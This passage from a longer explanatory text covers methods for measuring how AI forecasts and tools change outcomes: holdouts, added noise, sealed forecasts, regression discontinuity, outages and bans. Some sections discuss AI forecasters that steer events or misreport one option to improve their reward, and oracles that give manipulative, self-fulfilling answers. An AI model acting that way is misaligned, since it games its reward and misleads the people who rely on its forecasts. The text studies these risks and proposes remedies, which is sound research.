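METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem when it measured whether AI makes software developers faster. Its first trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), involved 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed tasks they wanted to complete, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it banned.

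Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers were wrong about the direction of the effect even though they had done similar work both with and without AI. This is a strong reason not to replace a holdout with a survey that asks users how much a system has helped them. The result applies to tools from early 2025 and to people working on large projects they knew well.

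The 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI. In the screen recordings the researchers checked, developers used no AI in 16.4% of the cases where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of the 54 where it was banned. AI use therefore differed between the two groups by about 78 percentage points (83.6% − 5.6%). Dividing 19% by 0.78 gives a slowdown of about 24% on tasks where permission determined whether developers used AI. This estimate assumes that permission made no difference on tasks where developers didn't use AI.

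A second trial began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. The researchers consider these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was banned. The researchers had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

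Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps out of the experiment, only 10 of the remaining 70 benefit, and the measured saving will be about 7%. The researchers therefore think their estimates probably understate how much AI now speeds developers up.

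Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop people from choosing tasks according to the rules, but even fewer might agree to take part if they could end up with no AI at all. METR has also considered shorter experiments with higher pay, and setting everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave participants eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, so the pilot avoided the main reason for refusing to take part. But it measured only the advantage of one model over another, and measuring the effect of having AI at all would require a group that works without it.

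## Varying, sealing or conditioning the forecast

METR's experiment took AI away from its participants, so they could refuse to work without it. An organisation can often measure a system's influence without switching it off, by changing its forecasts or restricting who sees them.

### Adding noise to the forecast

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, designed a method for companies such as search engines, where many models use one another's output. These companies can't list every way a forecast might affect later data, and switching one model off could disrupt the others. One of the paper's examples is a model that predicts whether a web page is news, partly from how often people click on it. If the search engine features pages with high scores, those pages get more clicks, which raises their scores further.

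In the simplest case, each point added to the current forecast adds β points to the next one. To estimate β, the company adds a small random number, ν, to each forecast before publishing it and keeps a record of ν. Chance alone determines ν, so it is unrelated to anything else about the page. If the next forecasts tend to be higher where ν was positive, publication must have caused the difference. The estimate is the slope from a regression of the next forecast on the noise:

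β̂ = Cov(next forecast, ν) / Var(ν).

Its standard error is approximately

σ / (σ_ν √n),

where σ is the natural spread (standard deviation) of the next forecasts, σ_ν is the spread of the noise and n is the number of cases. With a natural spread of 0.2, noise of 0.02 and 10,000 cases, the standard error is 0.2/(0.02 × 100), or 0.1. With a million cases it is 0.01. If β is really 0.2, the smaller study would barely detect it, while the larger one would measure it to within about 0.02.

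The company can get a more precise estimate by adjusting for the current forecast, which usually predicts much of the next one. Then σ is only the spread that the current forecast doesn't explain. If that is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the standard error halves, which would otherwise take four times as many cases.

The same regression works with outcomes in place of the next forecast, and it could help the video platform that had settled on a stable forecast of 75% for every cyclist. If the platform added noise, some cyclists would get a forecast of 77% and others 73%. About 75.4% of the first group and 74.6% of the second would watch, which gives a slope of 0.2. Lowering the forecast to 50%, which puts the video in a neutral position, should therefore reduce viewing by 0.2 × 25, or five points, to the true figure of 70%. With noise of two points, the platform would need about 92,000 cyclists for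 an 80% chance of detecting the slope. The calculation also assumes that viewing responds linearly to the forecast all the way from 75% down to 50%, although the noise rarely moves a forecast more than a few points.

Wager and colleagues extend the method to curved responses and to jumps, such as when a feature switches on once a score passes a threshold. But adding noise can only measure how the effects of different forecasts differ, so it can't detect an effect that every forecast has equally, as in the earlier example where any published rating doubled the risk of a bank run.

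To test the method, the researchers took logs from a model in use at a search engine and added simulated feedback to about 50,000 records. They recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the feedback broke some of the method's assumptions. This is good evidence that the method can find realistic feedback, but the researchers didn't add noise to the live search engine, so the test doesn't show how much feedback the search engine had.

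Adding more noise makes the measurement more precise but the published forecasts worse. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) illustrates this with a simulated year of weekly forecasts, in which the company uses each week's estimate of the feedback to correct the next week's forecasts. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 worked well. At 0.1 the corrections were erratic, and at 1.3 the later forecasts weren't good enough to make up for the poor early ones. These results apply to that simulation, where the natural random variation had a standard deviation of 1. The company also has to keep the original forecasts secret, because other teams could otherwise act on them instead of the published ones.

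### Assigning forecasts at random

A more drastic approach is to replace the forecast with a coin toss. The Oak School researchers did something similar when they picked children at random and told teachers to expect remarkable gains. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, turn the idea into a general test for yes-or-no forecasts:

1. For each case, toss a fair coin to choose a forecast of "yes" or "no".
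2. Give that forecast to the people who would normally act on it.
3. Record whether the event happens.
4. Compare how often it happened in the two groups, using a chi-squared test.

The test doesn't need a trained model, so an organisation can run it before building one. It does need random assignment, because pupils whom teachers expect to fail will fail more often than others even if the teachers' expectations have no effect.

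Let α₁ be the share of cases in which the event happens after a "yes" forecast, and α₀ the share after a "no". Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the minimum number of cases per group as

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

where 3.84 is the value that the chi-squared statistic must reach for significance at the 5% level. For rates of 50% and 55%, N is about 770. That number is too small for a reliable study. It is the size at which the expected statistic only just reaches the threshold, so chance would leave it below the threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about twice as many cases, or 1,560 per group.

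For any given number of cases, some pairs of rates are too close to tell apart. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these *regions of indistinguishability*. The table shows how wide the region is when one rate is as far above 50% as the other is below it.

| Cases per group | Gap detected about half the time | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 points | 19.4 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 6.2 points |
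| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

A hospital that can justify only 100 random forecasts per group would therefore probably miss an effect of ten percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that while a positive result shows that forecasts influence outcomes, a negative result doesn't rule out influence, because helpful and harmful effects can cancel out.

Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset collected to study this kind of influence, so their case study used records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the forecast and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was so small, and clicks were so rare, that the test detected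 it in only 52% of random samples of size 100,000.

The case study shows how the test performs on real data, but not whether forecasts influence shoppers, because a position on a page isn't a forecast. It also doesn't establish that men and women respond differently, which would require directly comparing the two effects.

### Sealing the forecast until the outcome is known

An organisation can also seal a forecast, which means storing it and showing it to nobody until the outcome is known. Like any private prediction, a sealed forecast cannot influence the outcome, so it can be accurate only through foresight.

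Sealing would distinguish the two pollsters described earlier, who both forecast 46% and were both exactly right. Publishing one of the forecasts had lowered the candidate's share from 48%. If that forecast had stayed sealed, it would have been two points too low, while the other pollster's would still have been correct. But a pollster who knew the forecast would be sealed would predict 48%. The system should therefore produce every forecast in the same way, and the organisation should then choose at random which ones to seal. Comparing outcomes in the sealed and published cases gives the average effect of publication, as a holdout does. Comparing the forecasts' errors shows how much of the system's accuracy depends on publication.

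The idea comes from research on AI oracles, systems that do nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that a highly capable oracle would choose answers that manipulate its users. They proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" occurs: the answer stays hidden and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. In all other cases people read the answer, but the oracle earns nothing. Its reward is

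R = I × S(outcome, answer),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a score that is highest on average for an honest answer. The best strategy is to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the design with a causal diagram. Events that follow a published answer have no effect on the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence them.

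Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the right sealed forecast is 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8. The only accurate public forecast would be 10.5. The network's error fell to zero in the sealed cases but not in the published ones.

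Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, since anyone who reads it knows that somebody has read it. This is a serious problem for an investor who wants to know what the company will earn, but the counterfactual answer, 6, is the number an evaluator lacks. It may also be the right answer for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that help them prevent the predicted outcome. In its version of the oracle, erasures happen only in an imagined world that the system uses for planning. No real answers are hidden, but evaluators have no real outcomes to check.

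Sealing real forecasts can be slow. An organisation that seals 1% of them needs 156,000 forecasts to obtain 1,560 sealed ones. Some questions also can't be answered unless somebody acts. To check a forecast of whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to give the treatment even when the forecast is sealed. Sealing also requires that users don't put the same question to another system, because the outcome would then reflect that system's influence. This is hard to prevent when several chatbots are available.

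Recommendations need a different arrangement, because a recommendation can be judged only if someone follows it. If an oracle recommends a research project, for example, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both that project and one chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its project does. The comparison is fair only if the recommendation itself doesn't help the project, for example by attracting better staff.

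A more speculative objection is that a very capable system might work out for itself that some answers come true because people believe them, and give such answers even though its training never rewarded them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a similar possibility, in which a model trained only on historical data starts steering events once it can influence them. Random sealing is a partial check. A system that can't tell which answers will be sealed would also give self-fulfilling answers in the sealed cases, where they would often be wrong. The check fails if the system can tell the cases apart, or if it steers so rarely that no sealed case reveals it.

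### Forecasting the result of each action

Sometimes no ordinary public forecast can be right, as in the election with complacent supporters. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers introduce social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. An outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. The outbreak therefore happens if its forecast chance is 50% or lower, and not otherwise.

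The solution is a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each action: 0% with distancing and 100% without. Both numbers are correct whatever the policymakers decide. This works because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the decision on distancing. In symbols, with Y for the outcome, A for the action and F for the forecast,

P(Y | A, F) = P(Y | A).

Boeken and colleagues call this *forecast-invariance*. It would fail if the forecast also frightened people into staying at home, whatever the official policy. The forecaster could then condition on people's own behaviour too, but would have to know every way the forecast could affect the outbreak. A hidden factor that affects both the decision and the outbreak would also be a problem.

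Zezulka and Genin recommend estimating risk separately with and without help, and conditional forecasts are similar. These forecasts make the counterfactual explicit but provide no evidence for it. If policymakers introduce distancing, nobody finds out whether the forecast of 100% without it was right.

### Why rewarding accuracy can reward steering

A forecaster can exploit the half of a conditional forecast that is never checked. Suppose a school asks an AI system to forecast the pass rates on two courses and then chooses the course with the higher forecast. The true pass rates are 50% on course A and 25% on course B, and the system earns more reward for a lower Brier score.

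If the system reports both rates honestly, the school chooses A and the expected score is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the system instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the school chooses B and the expected score improves to 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The pass rate is half what it could have been. The forecast for B was correct, and nobody discovers that the one for A was false because no pupil takes that course. Hudson uses these probabilities, as do Boeken and colleagues. The numbers come from a 2010 paper in which Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can both keep a single forecaster honest and let the decision-maker always choose the best action.

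Developers already use accuracy as a reward. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models trained with the Brier score as the reward, which improved their scores by 5% to 10%. After enough training, such models may start making forecasts close to 0% or 100%. The paper interprets these extreme forecasts as a sign that the model isn't searching and reasoning properly, so they aren't evidence of steering. When the questions concern events that are already over, no forecast can change the result, and a model can improve its score only by predicting better. The incentive to steer arises when people act on a forecast and its score is then used in training.

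Even without that feedback, a model could end up steering outcomes in other ways. Hudson mentions a model that searches possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Selection can also lead to steering. If customers keep only the forecasting services with the best records, services that happen to make events more predictable will survive more often, even if nobody designed them to do so.

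### What scoring rules can and cannot fix

For yes-or-no events, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the true probability as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for cases where the designer knows a limit on how strongly the forecast influences the event. But any rule that achieves high precision must penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. An AI model trained with such a rule might forecast badly at probabilities where the penalty is small.

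With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee such precision. Some error remains, and it grows at least in proportion to the strength of the forecast's influence on the outcome.

Boeken and colleagues take a different approach, which is to stop rewarding predictability. If an event happens with probability p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the forecaster's error and the second is unavoidable chance. Steering pays because it can shrink the second term, so they remove it. For n cases with the same forecast and the same action, in which the event happened in a share p̂, the new score is

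(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

On average this equals the first term alone. In the earlier bank-run example, announcing a certain run earned the best Brier score. Under the new rule, that forecast's expected score is 0.054², or about 0.003, which is worse than the zero earned by each of the correct forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. The newspaper no longer gains by exaggerating, but it has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast that keeps the bank safe. In the school example, lying about course A no longer improves the score, but it doesn't worsen it either.

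The school could also reward the forecaster mainly for results. Boeken and colleagues show that a reward based on how well the decision turns out, plus a small bonus for accuracy, gives the forecaster a reason both to identify the better course and to forecast its pass rate correctly. The bonus must be smaller than the difference between the courses, or the forecaster could again earn more by recommending the more predictable one. This scheme requires the school to put a number on everything it cares about, which is difficult if it wants more than a high pass rate.

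Hudson avoids that difficulty by using two forecasters and scoring each one relative to the other. Steering the school towards a more predictable course improves both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains. Suppose one honestly forecasts 50% for course A, the other claims 20%, and the school, which relies on the more favourable forecast for each course, chooses A. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the dishonest forecaster does worse by 0.09. Training models this way in a simple simulated environment removed manipulation they had already learned. The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows much less than the other, the better-informed one may again gain from steering.

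In another remedy, which Hudson credits to Chen and colleagues, the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen and counts scores for unlikely actions more heavily. This gives the forecaster a reason to be honest about every action, and it also produces evidence about actions that people would normally reject. However, the school must sometimes choose a course it believes to be worse.

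Changing the training can remove the reward for steering. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor to explain a fixed set of data, so that the consequences of its published forecasts never affect its training. They argue that this is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training would encourage that. Their proof depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are. Even if the proof holds, people would still react to the forecasts, so their influence would still need to be measured.

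Heitzig worries that a forecaster with several self-fulfilling answers, like the newspaper's, can steer the outcome by choosing which one to give. He proposes that the forecaster instead report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed mathematical rule. In simple cases, the set is a range. One end is the probability with no forecast, and the other is the probability reached by adjusting the forecast until it matches the result it produces. For the election in which an accurate forecast lowered a candidate's share from 48% to 46%, the range would be 46% to 48%, and its width would show the forecast's influence. The 48% would still be the forecaster's own estimate, which only sealed forecasts or a similar experiment could test.

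### Is it acceptable to alter people's forecasts?

Small amounts of noise do little harm when forecasts guide minor decisions. If a forecast has no influence, noise of two percentage points adds only 0.0004 to its expected squared error. But the same noise can matter a great deal near a cut-off. In the earlier ECMO example, the hospital offered treatment only to patients whose forecast chance of survival was at least 10%. With noise of two points, a patient whose forecast was 9% would be offered treatment about 31% of the time, and a patient whose forecast was 11% would be refused it about as often.

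A random number would then decide who gets a treatment that might save their life. But in that example, the noise could also have exposed the hospital's mistake. Some of the patients the hospital had stopped treating would have received ECMO and survived, and the next model would have been trained on their outcomes. The case for noise is strongest when the forecast is too imprecise to separate 9% from 11%, because chance already partly determines who falls above the cut-off.

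Secrecy is a separate problem, because hiding the original score from another engineering team is very different from misleading a doctor about a patient. A hospital could tell its doctors that forecasts contain small random changes without revealing the individual changes. The comparison would still be randomized, but doctors might rely less on forecasts they know are noisy, and the study would then underestimate the influence of unaltered forecasts.

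Coin-toss forecasts are much harder to defend. Nobody could justify giving a coma patient's family a random prognosis. Even at a school, many of the flags would be false, and some teachers might give up on pupils who were doing well. The Oak School researchers at least gave teachers only favourable expectations. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be wrong to use a model at all where its influence is subtle, experiments are too costly or unethical, and no other method can detect the influence. This standard is reasonable for intensive care but too strict for clothing recommendations.

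Sealing a forecast deceives nobody, but the organisation is withholding a warning. This raises the same objections as a holdout and is likewise easiest to justify at launch. Later, a gentler option is to run two versions of a model that the developers consider equally good and, where they disagree, show one of the two forecasts at random. Every user then gets a genuine forecast, and the disagreements provide the variation needed to measure the forecast's influence.

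## Causal inference when nobody randomised

Most organisations never run a holdout or vary their forecasts on purpose, so they only have logs of what the system forecast, for whom, and what happened next. Economists and epidemiologists often estimate effects from records like these by finding cases where some people were exposed to a treatment and similar people were not. A cut-off score, a delayed launch or a sudden ban can create such cases, and researchers have used all three to study AI systems.

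### When a log of forecasts is enough

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when such logs can show what a forecast did. Their target is the average outcome for people with features x if somebody set their forecast to ŷ:

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

E means the average, X is what the system knows about a person, Ŷ is the forecast and Y is the outcome. The "do" means somebody sets the forecast to ŷ, whatever the model would have produced. A developer who knew M could work out a new model's results before launching it by putting its forecasts into the formula.

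The difficulty is that a model usually gives the same forecast to everyone with the same features. Suppose a school forecasts each pupil's chance of failing from x, the share of lessons the pupil has missed, using the rule ŷ = 0.8x. Pupils who have missed half their lessons get a forecast of 40%, and 40% of them fail. Two explanations fit the school's records equally well:

failure rate = 0.8x

failure rate = 0.4x + 0.5ŷ.

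The forecast has no effect in the upper equation, while in the lower one each point added to the forecast raises the failure rate by half a point. If teachers had received a forecast of 0% for these pupils, 40% would still have failed under the upper equation and 20% under the lower one. More records from the same school wouldn't show which equation is right, because no two pupils with the same attendance ever received different forecasts. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that under a fixed forecasting rule, the data can't determine M without further assumptions.

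They give three conditions under which the data can identify the forecast's effect. One is random variation in the forecasts, such as the added noise described earlier. Another is a model more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose the school's rule were ŷ = 0.6x + 0.4x². If the lower equation is right, the failure rate becomes 0.7x + 0.2x². An analyst who knows that the direct effect of missed lessons on the failure rate is linear can attribute the x² term to the forecast and divide 0.2 by 0.4 to get the correct effect, 0.5. But the direct effect might also be curved, and the records can't rule that out.

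The remaining condition is that the system puts people into categories, such as high and low risk. The category then changes abruptly at a cut-off while people's features change gradually, which identifies the category's effect near the cut-off. To extend this result to everyone, the analyst has to assume that the category has the same effect whatever a person's features.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on American census data, simulating the forecasts' influence on outcomes. They trained a second model to predict outcomes from people's features and the original forecasts together. When one of the conditions held, the second model could predict outcomes under new forecasts. When none held, it predicted worse with the original forecasts than without them. This approach requires the organisation to have kept the forecasts that people saw, and it assumes that one person's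 forecast doesn't affect another person's outcome.

### Cases on either side of a cut-off

A *regression discontinuity* design compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it. For example, a school might flag every pupil with a risk score of 60 or more and offer them tuition.

| Risk score | Flagged | Pupils who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 56 to 58 | No | 57% |
| 58 to 60 | No | 59% |
| 60 to 62 | Yes | 51% |
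| 62 to 64 | Yes | 53% |

Of these flagged pupils, 52% fail, compared with 58% of the unflagged ones. That difference of six percentage points understates the benefit, because the flagged pupils were at higher risk to begin with. On each side of the cut-off, the failure rate rises by one percentage point for each point of the score. Extending both trends to the cut-off score of 60 gives a failure rate of 60% without a flag and 50% with one, so the estimated effect is −10 percentage points.

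The key assumption is that only the flag changes abruptly at the cut-off. It fails if a score of 60 also triggers a letter to parents, or if teachers can move favoured pupils above the cut-off. Interference is also a problem, because the gap in outcomes will exaggerate the benefit if flagged pupils take tuition places from those just below the cut-off.

Wisconsin's early warning system, which ran from 2012 to 2023 according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), created two cut-offs of this kind. It estimated each pupil's probability of graduating on time, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. It labelled pupils high-risk if this whole range was below 0.785, low-risk if the whole range was above it, and moderate-risk otherwise. Pupils with estimates below about 0.755 were therefore high-risk, and those with estimates above about 0.815 were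 low-risk.

Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils within 0.01 of each boundary. They estimated that the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points relative to the moderate label, the uncertain 5% effect mentioned earlier. They estimated that the moderate label raised it by 2.2 points relative to the low-risk label, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

The records cover about 215,000 pupils, but the 4.8-point estimate comes from 1,888 of them. The study would have needed about four times as many pupils near the boundary to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A wider range of scores would include more pupils, but they would be less alike.

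The design also measures only the effect of the label. Suppose a counsellor ignored the labels and gave equal help to pupils with scores of 0.75 and 0.76. The system would have influenced both pupils, but there would be no jump at the boundary. Measuring the effect of having the system at all requires comparing schools that have it with schools that don't. Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomised trial of another early warning system in 73 Midwestern schools. After a year, that system had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no detectable effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades.

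### Places that get the system at different times

When a company launches a system in one place before another, researchers can use *difference-in-differences*:

effect = (change where the system launched) − (change where it didn't).

Suppose the share of successful petitions on a website rises from 10% to 13% in countries that receive an AI writing tool, and from 9% to 11% in a country that doesn't have it yet. The estimated effect of the tool is 3 − 2, or one percentage point. The countries don't need to start at the same level, but the estimate relies on the assumption that their success rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

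The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada its AI tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares petitions from these countries between 2 October and 15 December 2023. The researchers found that access to the tool changed how people wrote their petitions but not how the petitions fared. An election or scandal in Australia could have distorted this comparison, so they also built one from other countries, which gave consistent results.

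The study measured the effect of access to the tool, whether or not people used it. Australians could also have used ChatGPT, which had been available for almost a year. The results therefore show what happened when Change.org built AI into its site, not what would happen if nobody used AI to write petitions.

Launching a tool in stages can mislead an analyst who compares later adopters with earlier ones. Suppose the tool's benefit grows by one point a month. The last region to receive it gains a point in the first month, but so does a region that has had it for half a year. The estimated effect is zero, although the tool is helping both regions. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing each region only with regions that don't have the tool yet.

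Another problem is that people choose when to adopt a system. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned risk-adjusted annual returns 3% to 5% higher than other funds. But a fund that hires better analysts may also adopt AI sooner, so the paper also examined what happened during ChatGPT outages, which no fund had chosen.

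### Outages and bans

An outage can serve as an *instrument*, meaning something that changes how much people use a system and affects the outcome in no other way. Researchers can divide the change in the outcome by the change in use, as in the holdout example where some teachers never read the flags. If an outage cuts the share of traders using a chatbot from 30% to 5%, and average trading falls by 2%, then trading by those who lost the chatbot fell by an average of 2%/0.25, or 8% of average trading. Researchers rarely know how many people stopped using the system, so most report only the change in the outcome.

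Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied share trading during ChatGPT outages. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), trading volume fell significantly, especially for companies that had just released news. Outages might be more common when demand for ChatGPT is high, such as on busy news days, but trading is usually heavier on those days, so this would tend to hide a fall in volume. A more serious concern is that some traders may have waited for the service to return, in which case the outage only delayed their trades.

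WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports on a study of whether investors follow the sentiment in ChatGPT's output, which trading volume doesn't show. Soon after ChatGPT's release, small investors' trades began to match the sentiment that the researchers had obtained from AI. The match disappeared during ChatGPT outages, which is good evidence that ChatGPT influenced the trades. If the trades and the AI's output had only reflected the same news, the match should have continued, because the news was still available.

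The small number of outages limits what these studies can show. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found 21 full ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. Each affected thousands of stocks at once, so the studies have far fewer independent events than their large datasets suggest. The effect may also depend on how many people use AI. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages, which suggests that AI was making the market more efficient. But in the paper's theoretical model, wider adoption eventually makes the market less efficient, because more traders make the same mistakes.

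Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and the ban lasted four weeks. Three papers used it to study programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, by comparing Italians with programmers elsewhere. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) covered the first days of the ban. The same two economists studied the ban again in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole ban.

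| Study | Time after the ban began | Result for programmers overall | Result for less experienced programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky | Two working days | About 50% fewer software releases among those with a listed employer or organisation | Similar fall among those with few followers |
| *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* | Four days | No significant change in the amount or quality of work | More work, of better quality |
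| Bonabi and colleagues | Four weeks | 6.4% less coding activity | Largest losses |

The 50% figure is the weakest of these results. On a typical day, 2.4% of the programmers released a finished version of their software, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. This was the only significant result among eight comparisons for those two days, which covered four measures of output in two groups of programmers. The effect disappeared over the next three working days.

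The ban may also have affected output in other ways. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians quickly turned to tools for bypassing internet restrictions, and they suspect that the time this took explains the brief drop in releases. If so, the ban wasn't a valid instrument for the effect of ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues report checks suggesting that people who evaded the ban or switched to another AI system had little effect on the study's results.

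The two later papers disagree about whether less experienced programmers were better off without ChatGPT. Both could be right if beginners at first saved time they would have spent correcting ChatGPT's mistakes, and missed its help only later. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short a time to judge software projects. A longer period includes more of the work, but it also leaves more time for other events in Italy to affect coding. There was only one ban, so even in a study of many programmers, anything else that reduced coding in Italy that month would look like an effect of losing ChatGPT.

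Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI lost about 9% during the ban compared with shares in less exposed ones. This shows the effect investors expected the technology to have, which may differ from its actual effect.

### A comparison built from several others

Sometimes no single place or group makes a good comparison, but a mixture of several does. The *synthetic control* method chooses a weighted average that closely tracked the affected series before the system arrived. The effect at time t is

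effect = yₜ − (w₁y₁ₜ + w₂y₂ₜ + … + wₖyₖₜ),

where yₜ is the affected series, y₁ₜ to yₖₜ are the unaffected ones, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1.

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test whether ChatGPT has changed how people talk. Early versions of ChatGPT greatly overused certain words, such as "delve". The researchers transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged unscripted, because the AI might have written the word in a script. They then calculated the monthly share of episodes containing "delve".

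ChatGPT became available in most of the English-speaking world at once, so the researchers compared words instead of countries. They considered 100 words whose popularity had changed in a similar way to that of "delve" over the previous six years. They included only words that ChatGPT used about as often as people did. They also left out words close in meaning to "delve", possibly including "explore", because people who say "delve" more often may say those words less.

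In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its synthetic control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education result fell just short of statistical significance. Use of the word fell slightly in sports podcasts.

The researchers checked the result by pretending that ChatGPT had affected each of the 100 comparison words in turn. None departed from its own synthetic control as sharply as "delve" did, which gives a p-value of 1/101, the lowest this test can produce. They also repeated a wider analysis of the words that ChatGPT most overused, using 28 false release dates. These words showed no average change when the period studied ended before the real release.

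The method assumes that nobody changed their speech in anticipation of ChatGPT, that the comparison words tracked "delve" closely before the release and would have kept doing so, and that ChatGPT did not affect how often people used the comparison words. Yakura and colleagues consider the last assumption the hardest to defend, because ChatGPT might have changed the use of every word. If it had made the comparison words 10% more common, the true rise in "delve" would be about 58% (1.44 × 1.10 = 1.58). If it had made them 10% less common, the true rise would be about 30%, so ChatGPT would have changed how people speak in either case.

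The estimated effect also depends on when it is measured. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the six months to April 2026, the last in the data, it was 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a general sample. By then, the word had become known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. An evaluator with only the later data might conclude that ChatGPT had never made the word more popular.

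The same paper supports its main finding with a randomised experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After a break, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% noticed anything unusual about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that a short conversation can change word choice for at least a few minutes, but not how long the change lasts.

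### Monitoring a system that changes its own data

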